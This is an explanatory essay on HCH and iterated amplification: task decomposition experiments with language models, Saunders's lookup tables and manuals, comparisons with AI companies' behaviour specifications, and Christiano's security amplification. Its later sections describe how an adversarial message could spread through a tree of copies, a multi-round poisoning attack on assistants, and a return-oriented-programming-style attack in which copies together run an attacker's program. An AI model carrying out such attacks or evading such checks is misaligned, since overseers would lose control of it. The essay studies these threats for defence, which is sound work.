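With language models, researchers can vary the size of a step far more easily, but they measure it in actions or text instead of minutes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went to the extreme of one move per call, using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, one moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves.

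Each call gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system sampled at least three answers, discarded any that were overlong or badly formatted, and took a vote among the rest. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error. Leading models that attempted the puzzle in a single run had solved it with up to five or six disks, but their success rate collapsed when there were more.

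Meyerson and colleagues also calculate how the cost depends on the number of moves per call. If each move is right with probability p and a call covers m moves, the expected cost is roughly proportional to

1/pᵐ⁻¹

for a fixed number of votes. If one move in a thousand goes wrong, calls of 1,000 moves cost 2.7 times as much as calls of one move, and calls of 10,000 moves about 22,000 times as much. The reason is that votes count only when whole sequences agree, and long sequences rarely come out right.

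This contradicts the formula for reading in, under which very short calls are inefficient, because the cost model counts each move but includes no fixed amount for understanding the task. That is reasonable for the Towers of Hanoi, where a short prompt contains everything the next call needs, but it would be wrong for the relay programmers. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test execution apart from insight. They put the strategy in the prompt, defined a step in advance, and left the discovery of good decompositions as an open problem.

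Supplying the steps doesn't always help, however small they are. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.4 received a mathematics problem with its answer and wrote a list of milestones for a weaker model, gpt-oss-20b. One version of the list had about two large milestones and the other about eight small ones. The two versions led to the same outcome in 28 of 33 groups of problems, and the weaker model recovered between 10 and 13 groups whichever version it received. The title attributes the difficulty to composition, which means combining steps that the model can already solve. HCH leaves that work to the copy who asked the subquestions.

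*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) studies cases that require five linked decisions about value-added tax. If each decision were right 95 per cent of the time and errors were independent, 77 per cent of cases would come out right. But putting a product in the wrong category distorts the later decisions about jurisdiction, rate and exemption. Voting on a later decision can't correct this, since every vote is based on the same mistake. The paper therefore doesn't assume that more calls give better results.

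### Language models that find the steps

HCH needs the person at each node to work out how to break up the question. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) leave a comparable job to a language model. Their system stores a long text outside the model. The model decides how to split the text, and writes programs to search it, cut it up and call a language model on the pieces. In the main experiments, GPT-5 wrote the programs and the smaller GPT-5 mini answered the calls.

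They varied how many levels of calls the system allowed. The table gives its scores, out of 100, on four tasks: answering questions about a codebase, combining facts from among 1,000 documents, labelling and counting nearly every entry in a list, and comparing nearly every pair of entries.

| Set-up | Code | Documents | Every entry | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
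| Text stored outside, no calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the code and document tasks, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the model rather than from delegation. GPT-5 alone scored so badly there partly because the inputs were too long for it to read at once. Delegation helped much more when the answer depended on every entry or every pair. Its effect also varied by model. When Qwen3-Coder was the top-level model, adding the first level of calls lowered the code score from 66 to 56. The test of pairs had only 20 questions, so the steady rise in its scores from 58 to 76 deserves some caution.

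These results show that a model can find a workable way to divide a long text, but they do not show that it can divide difficult reasoning. Labelling one entry in a list requires no knowledge of the others. The tasks contain nothing like the relay's bug, which was hard because of how the parts fitted together.

Models can also divide a task too much. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeats the core experiments with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and reports redundant calls, long delays and answers that no longer followed the required format. This is a known risk for HCH, because a copy of the human can always ask another question and so needs some sense of when to stop.

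*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes earlier work by Xu and colleagues that explains much of this pattern. They split the error in piecewise reading into three parts: confusion, which grows with the amount a model reads at once; dependence between pieces, which splitting loses; and mistakes in combining the results. By varying the size of the pieces, they found that splitting helps when confusion grows fast enough and the dependence is manageable. A position in the Towers of Hanoi has little such dependence, while a film review whose meaning is scattered over 5,000 characters has a great deal, so no step size can be right for every question. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) still lists the best size as an open question and suggests that it may also depend on model size.

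### Calls that last hours

Much of the interest in ten-minute calls came from the idea that machines could imitate a person only over short stretches, a constraint that has since loosened. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

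If a model can finish a task that takes a person a working day, the designer of a tree no longer has to limit calls to minutes just to keep them within the model's abilities. A success rate of one half would be far too low for a tree with a billion calls, but the horizons still allow calls well over ten minutes long. The longer horizons don't make training examples cheaper. The time a task takes people also doesn't convert directly into a number of model steps. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that a model may need only four to eight actions for document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes, but 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length.

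Completing a task is also different from doing what a particular person would have done. METR's measure counts a result as a success if it meets the standard, however the model produced it. HCH requires the answer Hugh himself would give, including his doubts and the value he places on a saving twenty years away. A model could choose the better transit design more often than Hugh and still weigh the passengers and the money differently from him.

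In the study by Evans and colleagues, algorithms had to predict people's answers rather than the truth. For comparison, the researchers included a predictor that was given every correct answer and always predicted that people would choose it with full confidence. Its error was 0.216 on the estimates and 0.242 on the political statements, much worse than predicting 50 per cent every time. The correct answers improved the predictions only when the researchers combined them with how confident people usually were, which reduced the error to about 0.11 on both tasks.

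## Free judgment, a written manual or a lookup table

So far Hugh has decided how to spend his time at a node. A designer can also tell him how to spend it, and the tree's answers then reflect the designer's thinking as well as Hugh's. Alignment researcher William Saunders wrote about this choice on LessWrong because he thought a common picture of HCH gave people the wrong reason to expect it to be safe. In that picture, an ordinary, well-meaning person sits at every node and does what seems sensible. Saunders compared it with two others in which much of the thinking happens before anyone asks the tree a question.

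### Bob, Alice's table and Alice's manual

Saunders named the ordinary picture after Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker there called Bob acts as one node in the tree, with a short time for each call. He and his fellow workers do all their thinking during the calls. A claim that the tree is safe would rest on Bob meaning well, reasoning with human concepts, and having to put everything he passes on into ordinary language, which somebody could monitor. If every step is one that a person would take, one might hope that the whole process stays close to human values.

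With a lookup table, nobody thinks during the calls. Alice leads a team of AI safety researchers who write down 100 million queries that they claim capture all human reasoning. For each query, they also write the subquestions to send out and a short program that combines the replies. Such a list can exist only if a limit on how much each call can read keeps the possible inputs few and short. Bob no longer answers queries, so his good intentions don't matter. The claim of safety rests on what Alice's team knows about AI safety, what it has proved about the table, and how the table has performed in practice.

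At ten minutes per entry, 100 million entries would take about 8,300 working years, or 83 years for a team of a hundred. But Cousin_it's tree of 1.1 billion calls would use each entry eleven times on average in a single run, so Alice's team can justify spending longer on an entry than Bob spends on a call.

In Saunders's remaining model, the overseer's manual, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split and answer questions corrigibly, and hires Bob to apply it. The team has thought about decomposition in advance and has run many experiments with people like Bob, so it knows roughly what someone who has studied the manual will write. During a call, Bob works out which rules fit the question, and the team monitors the quality of his work. The claim of safety again rests on the team's knowledge, proofs and tests, but also on a prediction that Bob will use the manual as the team expects. Bob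 has to learn the manual before anyone copies him, or he would spend every call reading it.

Saunders thought that Bob on his own might be safer than a computation with no human in it, but found it hard to trust such a tree as it grew, because some copy might hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. For example, a copy with a difficult scheduling question might ask for a program that finds the best plan and pass on its output without anyone having examined what the program counts as "best". A team that studies the whole design might foresee this and forbid it, but Bob may not realise there is anything to forbid, because he sees only one question at a time. Saunders left open how much design of this kind a tree needs.

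### A table too large to write down

Saunders described Bob with his manual as, in effect, a compressed lookup table. Once the designer fixes the person, time budget, manual and reading limits in N(h, t, i, r), each permitted message leads to one response, apart from chance variation. A list pairing every permitted message with its response could replace Bob, who is needed in the tree only because that list is too long to write. Together, Bob and his manual describe the list briefly, and Bob can produce any entry when given the message.

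Saunders uses translation as an analogy. Writing down a German translation of every possible ten-word English sentence would take too much time and space, but people can learn to translate any such sentence on request. Even if grammar and sense left only ten choices for each word, there would be ten billion sentences. Translating them at one minute each would take 83,000 working years.

The analogy also helps to show what Alice gives up by not writing the list. She can inspect any entry in a written table before the tree starts. With Bob, she has seen only the responses to the messages she tried on him. If he fails on a fraction p of messages, he will pass n randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, Alice needs about

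n = 3/p

tests without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, that is three million tests, or 375 working years at 15 minutes each. The result also holds only for messages like the ones she tested, and an attacker looks for a message that is different. This is presumably why Saunders wanted the team to model how Bob produces his answers as well as to collect results.

Translation is an easier case than decomposition because anyone who knows both languages can mark a translation, while there is no answer key for the best subquestions about a transit system. Translators also learn a great deal from practice that isn't in any grammar book. If the same is true of decomposition, much of the compressed table is not in the manual but in Bob's head, where Alice can't read it.

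The choice also changes which failures can occur. A table has no lapses, because the same entry gives the same response every time. This also means that asking ten copies of the node can't expose a bad entry, but an entry stays correct once the team has corrected it. Bob can still lapse when he has a manual, and other copies can catch that. If the manual contains a bad rule, all the copies will follow it.

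### One question at three kinds of node

This example is invented and does not come from Saunders. Someone asks, "Which antibiotic gets rid of the flue fastest? I fly on Friday." The writer means "flu", but a simple spellchecker would miss the error because "flue" is a real word for a duct in a chimney. The question also wrongly assumes that antibiotics cure flu. Flu is caused by a virus, and antibiotics act on bacteria.

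Bob on his own reads "flu" without noticing the mistake. Whether he catches the false premise depends on what he knows. If he also believes that antibiotics treat flu, he may ask which ones doctors commonly prescribe, how quickly each one works, and whether any is a problem on a plane. All the replies could be accurate, and he would still recommend a drug that does nothing for flu. Another worker on the real Mechanical Turk might object, but in HCH the other workers are copies of Bob and believe what he believes.

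If Alice's team thought of this question, the table may contain the best answer of the three. A doctor on the team could have spent an afternoon on it, and the entry would begin by correcting the premise. But the team filed the entry under "flu", so a node that looks for an exact match finds nothing under "flue" and has to return a default such as "no entry". The team could add a program that picks the most similar question, which works here but is dangerous where a single letter changes the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not".

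Now suppose Bob has a manual with two relevant rules. One tells him to replace a word that makes no sense in context with the most similar word that does, and to mention the change in his reply. The other tells him to list what a question takes for granted and to check each item by asking about the facts behind it. Bob lists the assumptions that the person has flu, that antibiotics cure flu, and that a cure by Friday is possible. He then asks two copies "What causes flu?" and "What do antibiotics act on?" They reply "a virus" and "bacteria", and he sees that antibiotics don't cure flu.

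The second rule helps a Bob who knows both facts but has never put them together. Its wording matters, because if he had asked "Do antibiotics cure flu?", a copy might have said yes. If Bob knows neither fact, the rule can't supply them, and he needs either something to read or a manual with some medical information.

Checking premises also takes up call time, and this question has several, including the date of the flight. The team could tell Bob to check only the premises that matter, but then he would again have to use his own judgment to decide which ones do.

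### Must the researchers foresee everything?

Wei Dai objected to seeing the table and the manual as simply stronger versions of HCH, because they lose something that had made people optimistic about Christiano's approach. He quoted Daniel Dewey, who had compared that approach with highly reliable agent design, a more formal line of research associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dewey expected that a system that learns to reason in ways people endorse would cope better with unanticipated problems. He thought the formal approach depends on researchers noticing and solving every critical problem of reasoning before anyone builds the system. Dai asked whether a lookup table doesn't put Alice's team in the same position. A manual would too, to the extent that Bob only applies what the team has put into it.

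Saunders agreed "to some extent", conceding that a table needs some way to resolve all its mistakes, which could take a lot of resources. Bob with a manual can reason somewhat more robustly. For instance, he can understand a question with a typo that the table couldn't handle. But Saunders also conceded that when Bob's reading is strictly limited, there is little left for him to notice and correct.

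He still saw a difference from the formal approach, which would aim for a design with a much shorter description. A table is enormous, so it has room for redundancy. The team can automatically add every misspelling of a question that leaves its meaning unchanged, as well as a thousand different sanity-check questions to flag when something has gone wrong.

The first of these measures is feasible for a machine, if not for a person. A question of 60 characters has roughly 3,200 versions with one wrong, missing, extra or swapped letter, so 100 million questions become about 320 billion. A program can generate them, though somebody has to find a way to exclude those that change the meaning. Typos are also a known problem, whereas Dai was worried about problems that nobody has noticed.

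Sanity checks reach further, since a check can catch a mistake that its author never imagined. They fail together, however, if the mistake is of a kind that the whole team would take for good reasoning. Suppose that a fraction b of mistakes are like this, and that each check catches any other mistake with probability c, independently of the rest. After k checks, the fraction of mistakes that remains is

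b + (1 − b)(1 − c)ᵏ.

If each check catches half of the ordinary mistakes and b is 1 per cent, ten checks leave 1.1 per cent of the mistakes, and a thousand still leave 1 per cent. More entries therefore greatly reduce ordinary errors but don't protect against shared blind spots. Saunders seems to accept this limit. He wrote that the team needs processes it believes can correct any way reasoning goes wrong, which he thought could be easier than the formal approach but "still tricky to get right".

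Free judgment has the same problem, because every copy of Bob has Bob's blind spots. His may differ from the team's, so a manual could tell him to stop and report when the rules produce an absurd result. But whenever Bob departs from the rules, Alice can't rely on her tests to predict what he will do. If he never departs from them, all he adds to the lookup table is compression. The most useful departures are ones the team would approve of and can roughly predict, such as reading "flue" as "flu". Deciding in advance what Bob should do is much harder when a rule that normally protects the user seems wrong to him in a particular case.

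Another commenter thought that the table and the manual sounded a lot like "good old-fashioned AI", the older tradition of programming intelligence as explicit rules. If so, HCH has done little to reduce the problem of specifying what an aligned system should do. Saunders replied that HCH could make it easier to specify such a rule-based computation, but that it's hard to argue this rigorously without an actual specification. He added that Bob's humanity might contribute something to alignment, but that it needs "a larger story" about why the whole computation is safe.

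A more modest advantage of manuals is that they can reduce misunderstandings between workers, even if they don't foresee every problem. One commenter worried that errors would build up as messages passed from worker to worker, because each understands words a little differently. Saunders answered that a manual can define terms and give examples of how to read a question, and that the people who write a lookup table can agree on meanings among themselves. The problem is smaller in HCH proper because copies of one person already share a vocabulary, but they don't share a context. A copy who writes "total cost" may be thinking of thirty years of maintenance, while the copy who receives the phrase thinks of the construction bill.

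### How AI companies now make the same choice

Companies that train language models also have to decide how much to leave to judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic decided for its Claude models. Clear rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and they make violations easier to identify. But rules fail to anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. Anthropic generally favours good values and judgment, with a few hard constraints that Claude should keep to even if someone convinces it that ethics requires otherwise. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation so well that it could write the rules itself. *Claude's new constitution*, also from Anthropic, describes the company's earlier constitution as a list of standalone principles.

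Askell and colleagues also say that rules make the most sense when errors have severe consequences, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, and when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. An HCH node arguably meets all three conditions. A mistake can travel up through a tree of a billion calls, the person has to handle messages unlike any he has seen, and someone may have written one of them to manipulate him. Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced professional who understands the relevant considerations and doesn't need a checklist, but the copy of Hugh who estimates construction costs has received one sentence and doesn't know what the estimate is for. By Anthropic's criteria, the case for a manual is stronger in HCH than it is for Claude.

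Anthropic also prefers judgment because of how training on rules might affect a model. Askell and colleagues fear that if Claude learned to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help, it might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Reading a manual is unlikely to change Bob's character. But iterated amplification trains a model on the answers Bob gives while following the manual, and that model could learn the wrong lesson from them.

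OpenAI relies more on explicit guidance. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its public framework for model behaviour, which combines hard rules, defaults that users or developers can override, lists of considerations for grey areas, and short examples. One of OpenAI's reasons for being so specific is close to Saunders's idea of compression. A model rarely knows the user's full situation, so it helps to prepare guidance by "compressing many judgment calls" into text, which makes responses to similar prompts more alike. The copy of Hugh at a node also rarely has the full context. OpenAI also found that some rules become unnecessary as models improve. It used to tell models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training.

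OpenAI makes Wei Dai's point in a different context when it compares the Model Spec to a written constitution that can't anticipate every case. It runs a suite of test scenarios to see whether models interpret the text as intended. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents the suite as a measure of how well models follow the Spec. These tests are the nearest existing counterpart to Alice's experiments with people like Bob. Like those experiments, they use a limited number of examples, so they leave the same doubt about untested cases.

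The Model Spec now has a rule for questions like the one about antibiotics. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A larger revision on 29 October made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the document. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that being faithful to intent does not mean obeying instructions to the letter. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may assume that they still want the predictable hours they mentioned earlier, provided it states the assumption and lets them correct it.

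In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi quotes a passage from the revised spec about two ways a model can go wrong. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody fully anticipated, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI's solution is for the model to raise what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. Thezvi still reads the document as a set of rules for action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character. He also complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a reader what to do in difficult cases. A manual for Bob could easily have the same fault, since the cases Alice's team readily agrees on are also the ones where Bob least needs help.

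Thezvi mentions another new provision, that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. In HCH, the copies do nearly everything by delegating. Every copy has the same manual, so Bob can't ask another copy to take a forbidden step, but he could split that step into individually permitted pieces, perhaps without realising it. The manual could easily include a rule against this, but a copy who sees only one of the pieces would find it hard to follow.

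### Where the comparison fails

A model in a chat can ask the user what they meant. At a node in HCH, the question comes from another copy, who is waiting for a reply. Bob can send back "Did you mean flu?", but that ends his call, and the copy above him has to start a new one. The companies' documents also deal with conflicts that rarely arise at a node, such as a user who wants something that an app's developer has ruled out. A manual for HCH would mostly cover how to split questions and combine answers.

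The texts also have different purposes. Anthropic uses its constitution in training to form Claude's values, and OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people who want to understand and debate how its models should behave. Bob already has values when he opens the manual, and the point of HCH was to find out what follows from them after a great deal of thought. If the manual specifies how much a saving in twenty years is worth today, the tree's choice between two transit designs reflects the judgment of Alice's team. With a lookup table, Bob's judgment doesn't influence any answer.

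Finally, both companies expect to correct their documents over time. OpenAI usually aims for behaviour no more than three months ahead of what its models do, and it acknowledges that current models don't yet fully reflect the October revision, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. Users and researchers notice bad answers, and the company changes the text or the training. Alice's team could also revise its manual between rounds of training, but only if someone notices that an answer is bad. HCH is meant for questions too hard for anyone to answer alone, and for many of them nobody outside the tree could tell whether an answer is bad.

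## Limiting what each human reads

A manual tells Bob how to respond to a message, but he has to read the message before applying any rule, and reading it may change what he wants to do. An attack could be a clever argument, a threat, or a string of words that exploits some quirk of his brain, and adding more copies of him doesn't protect against it. Christiano's preferred defence is an input limit, which lets each copy read too little text to contain an attack.

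### How one message can turn a tree

Suppose a copy at the bottom of cousin_it's ten-level tree opens a document that contains an attack. He stops cooperating and puts the attack in his reply. The copy above reads the reply and does the same, and after nine replies the attack reaches Hugh at the top, so a single call out of 1.1 billion can decide the tree's answer. Any compromised copy who still has subquestions to send can also put the attack in those, which spreads it to branches where nobody opened the document.

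An attack can also start inside the tree. A copy who lapses may write one on purpose, which turns one copy's chance failure into a failure that other copies share. Copies can also find an attack by searching. If they compare a million proposals and keep the most convincing one, it may convince them for bad reasons. Christiano expects this from any system that optimises aggressively for a person's approval. A message that makes its readers repeat it will also become more common than one that doesn't, even if nobody designed it to spread.

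The risk grows with the size of the tree. If one call in a billion produces an attack, a tree of a million calls has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing at least one, and cousin_it's tree has a 67 per cent chance.

Training doesn't remove the weakness, because a model that imitates Hugh well will also imitate how he reacts to an attack. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and one commenter described an attack that takes effect only after many rounds of training. The attacker feeds the first, weak model inputs that slightly distort its picture of the world, and a much more capable successor later acts on the distortion. In the commenter's version, a set of personal assistants "start a communist revolution" many rounds after the attacker plants the right ideas in them.

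### High and low bandwidth

Saunders distinguished two versions of the overseer, his word for the person at a node. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each call and may read as much of the question and the replies as he can in that time. The only real requirement in Saunders's description is that he tries to help. A low-bandwidth overseer can read the question and the replies to his subquestions only if they come from a fixed, finite set of inputs. He can forward longer texts to other copies but cannot look at them. Saunders warned that people tend to picture the high-bandwidth overseer, who seems natural, and then treat Christiano's optimism as support for that version, though Christiano was mainly optimistic about the low-bandwidth one.

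Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't be. Saunders converted these numbers into amounts of text and image:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
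| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Messages in typical English can be longer because the language is predictable, as if each word were one of about six equally likely choices. A set of 10⁸ messages therefore has room for the ten-word messages people usually write, but not for every ten-word message. An attacker who needs a strange combination of words has a limit closer to the one in the second row, where two words use up the whole set.

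The limit protects a copy only if it covers everything he reads during a call. If it applied to each message separately, a copy who read a question and ten replies could see any of 10⁸⁸ combinations, far more than the number Christiano considers unsafe. If the total must stay at 10⁸, ten yes-or-no replies account for a factor of about 1,000, which leaves about 100,000 possible questions, the equivalent of six words of typical English.

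Few questions about a transit system fit into six words, so the copies need pointers. Christiano's method for this, meta-execution, might work as follows in the transit example. The top copy sees only "How should we answer [1]?", where [1] stands for the user's question together with the builder's hundred-page proposal. He asks another copy what [1] consists of and learns that it is a question [2] about a document [3]. He asks for the parts of [3] that deal with cost, receives a new pointer, and passes it on. Copies further down open the pointers and see a few words each. If the tunnelling chapter contains a long, brilliant and dishonest argument, no copy reads it in full. But the copies also can't use any skill that depends on seeing the whole text at once.

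### The argument for security amplification

Christiano calls the aim security amplification, which means combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. His argument needs a number k that measures the complexity of a query, his term for anything one can ask in a text conversation. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k₀ the complexity of the foundational queries, which are too simple to split any further. Christiano hopes that

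k₀ < kₐ.

If so, the group can split any query into pieces simpler than the simplest attack on one person, and pieces that simple can't corrupt anyone. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one person. If each member is then replaced by a group, the simplest attack should become more complex again. After enough rounds, nobody could feasibly find an attack.

To get there in a realistic number of rounds, each round must multiply the difficulty of finding an attack. If every round adds five bits to the simplest attack, an attacker has to search 32 times as long after one round and about 10¹⁵ times as long after ten.

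This works only if there is a way to split queries without ever showing anyone the whole query, and a measure of complexity under which every query above k₀ splits into strictly simpler ones. The queries below k₀ must also be safe, and a group of corrigible copies must be corrigible as a group, which doesn't follow from the other conditions. Even complete success would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, and a trained model may have acquired others in training.

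### Why a subquery can be simpler than the query

To define complexity, Christiano imagines that somebody asks him to pick a query at random. He could type random characters or ask about an event in his life, and he considers all such methods that aren't deliberately malicious. Let µ(Q) be the probability that he ends up with the query Q. Then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, each extra bit of complexity halves the probability that he picks the query. A query with probability 1 in 10⁸ has a complexity of about 27 bits, and one with probability 1 in 10³⁰ has about 100 bits.

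One method matters more than the others. Half of the time, Christiano picks a random query and then takes one of the subqueries that come up in answering it. Suppose that each query has N subqueries, and that the subquery Q′ comes up in answering any of the queries Q₁, Q₂, and so on. He uses this method with probability ½ and then picks Q′ from the N subqueries with probability 1/N, so

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

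Now let Q be the query that somebody actually asked, and let s be its share of the sum in brackets. This share is also the probability that a person who sees only Q′ would guess Q correctly. The sum equals µ(Q)/s, and taking logarithms gives

k(Q′) ≤ k(Q) + log₂(2N) − log₂(1/s).

The last term is the amount of information about Q, in bits, that the subquery leaves out. If it is larger than log₂(2N), the subquery must be simpler than the query. With 16 subqueries, log₂(2N) is log₂(32) = 5, so each subquery has to leave out more than five bits about Q to meet this condition.

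Christiano gives the example of the subquery "when did [a] happen?" A copy who sees only this subquery can't tell whether the answer will help settle if [a] was a cause of the Great Depression or a consequence of the Spanish flu. If the subquery could come from a thousand equally likely queries, it discards about ten bits, and with 16 subqueries per query its complexity is at least five bits lower than the query's. If it could come from only eight, it discards three bits, and the formula allows its complexity to be up to two bits higher than the query's.

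Reducing 10³⁰ to 10⁸ means removing 73 bits, which takes 15 rounds of splitting if each round removes five. Cousin_it's tree has only nine rounds, with ten subquestions per copy. The formula guarantees the same reduction there only if a copy has at most about a 1 in 5,600 chance of guessing the question above his own. Keeping the chance that low conflicts with giving him useful context. A copy who prices the tunnels will do better if he knows that the line must open before the Olympics, but that detail also narrows down which question he is helping to answer.

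The formula gives a worst case, and Christiano expected the real reduction to be larger. A plainly simple subquery is more probable because he might also have picked it by other methods. If the original queries vary a lot, each subquery also has more possible origins.

He still doubted the measure itself. He thought a better one would probably need the network of questions and subquestions to be a small-set expander, a network in which every small group of questions has many links to questions outside it. Otherwise a narrow family of odd questions might keep breaking down into one another without getting simpler.

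Another problem is that attackers don't pick queries at random. A message may have a probability of one in 10³⁰ under µ, but someone who understands Hugh's weaknesses may still write it in an afternoon. Complexity is a good measure of an attack's difficulty only when finding the attack requires a long search.

### How Christiano arrives at 10⁸

Whether the foundational queries are safe depends on who reads them. Christiano assumes the reader is a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher briefed on every known issue. A tester who thinks of a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces roughly 200,000 a year, so ten testers produce about two million. Testers can save time by writing a procedure that generates many queries at once, since they need to try only the ones that might be attacks. Christiano suspects that with a little deliberate effort, they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times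 as often as random sampling would. Two million of their queries would then find as many attacks as 20 million to 2 billion random ones.

He concluded that it would be easy to test whether 100 million random queries contain an attack. He would be surprised if the search found an attack that worked on a careful overseer, and if it did, he thought one could probably strengthen the overseer. For that reason, he felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries. He felt "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and didn't know at what point between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

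These figures mostly reflect how many queries people can test, not the size of any known attack. At 200,000 queries a year, one tester would need 500 years to test 10⁸ queries, so five hundred testers could do it in a year. One tester would need 5 × 10²⁴ years for 10³⁰ queries. The 30 seconds allowed per query covers only thinking of it. Watching a person respond to 10⁸ queries, at 15 minutes per call, would take about 12,500 working years.

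Even if tests on random queries found no failures, considerable risk would remain. By the rule that n tests without a failure put the failure rate below 3/n, 100 million clean tests would still allow three attacks per 100 million queries, or about 33 in cousin_it's tree. Wei Dai's more basic objection to relying on testers is that an adversary even slightly smarter than they are will find weaknesses they missed.

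If the input set is small enough for testers to try every message, even a very clever adversary can send only a message they have already tried. Sampling doesn't allow this reply to Dai. Testing every message is conceivable for 10⁸ messages but impossible for 10³⁰. Christiano's shortcuts can't replace a complete test, because a tester who skips queries that look harmless may skip a harmful one.

In the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, another commenter pointed out that later rounds of amplification produce questions unlike any from the earlier rounds. Christiano agreed that one needs a guarantee about inputs one can't yet sample, and called this "clearly pretty hard". An input limit makes the guarantee easier to get, because a larger tree may send strange messages more often than a small one, but it can't send any from outside the allowed set.

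Somebody still has to work out how low-bandwidth copies should respond. One suggestion on the forum was to have a high-bandwidth tree design their rules and then shut the tree down, so that it faces fewer inputs. Someone replied that a corrupted tree could hide an attack in the design, which would then corrupt the people who inspected it. The answer was that a tree of 10¹⁵ copies might be large enough to design the rules and still small enough to avoid corruption, even if a tree of 10²⁰ copies were too large to avoid it.

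### Phrases, arguments and intuitions

Christiano tried out the idea on imagined weaknesses. If the overseer fails whenever he sees the words "not playing solitaire", different copies of him can read the separate words and pass on pointers to their meanings, so that nobody sees the phrase. If he fails even when he thinks of the phrase, the copies can vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't reliably make any of them come up with it. This wouldn't help if the dangerous words were as common as "one more", but Christiano thought a person with such a weakness would be too insecure to start from.

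A bad argument that people find compelling is harder to deal with, because somebody eventually has to judge it. A copy could judge whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] without opening all three pointers, and other copies could then review the record of how he reached his verdict. Christiano thought this could fail if an argument convinced him, the record of how it convinced him also seemed convincing, and so did the record of that review, and so on without end. More rounds of splitting would never remove such an argument. He couldn't construct a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survives every review should count as an attack.

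Some judgments are too small to split. A person may react immediately to a question without being able to say why, and an attacker could make the whole answer depend on a mistaken reaction. Christiano gives the example of someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture. He hoped that changing the argument around such a reaction would reveal the mistake.

Christiano later added a note to his proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own.

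### An attack that no copy sees

Eric Langlois won $3,000 of Christiano's prize for arguing that the tree can fail even if every copy in it is safe. He starts from the observation that meta-execution appears to be Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can. The copies could keep a program's memory behind one pointer and its current position behind another. Langlois pointed out that systems are often Turing complete by accident. Even the processor instruction that only moves data from one place to another is enough to build any program.

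He compared the danger to return-oriented programming, a hacking technique for attackers who can't add their own code. They instead make the computer run fragments of its existing code in an order that produces a different program. In HCH, the fragments would be the ordinary habits of cooperative copies. An input could lead the copies through a series of look-ups and comparisons that are each reasonable but together carry out what the attacker wants, without any copy having to read anything persuasive.

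Saunders added that an input limit may make this worse. A copy who sees only six words is hard to corrupt, but he also can't notice that the document they came from is suspicious, so the tree as a whole may be less secure even though each node is more secure.

Christiano described the winning point as an "intuition pump" for why security amplification might be harder than it seems, not as a proof that it fails. Even if the copies can run any program, an outsider can't choose the program or otherwise direct them as long as the copies treat the input only as material to examine. But a useful tree has to follow some of the user's instructions, and a copy who sees only six words may be unable to tell an instruction from a quotation.

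### Persuasion in short messages

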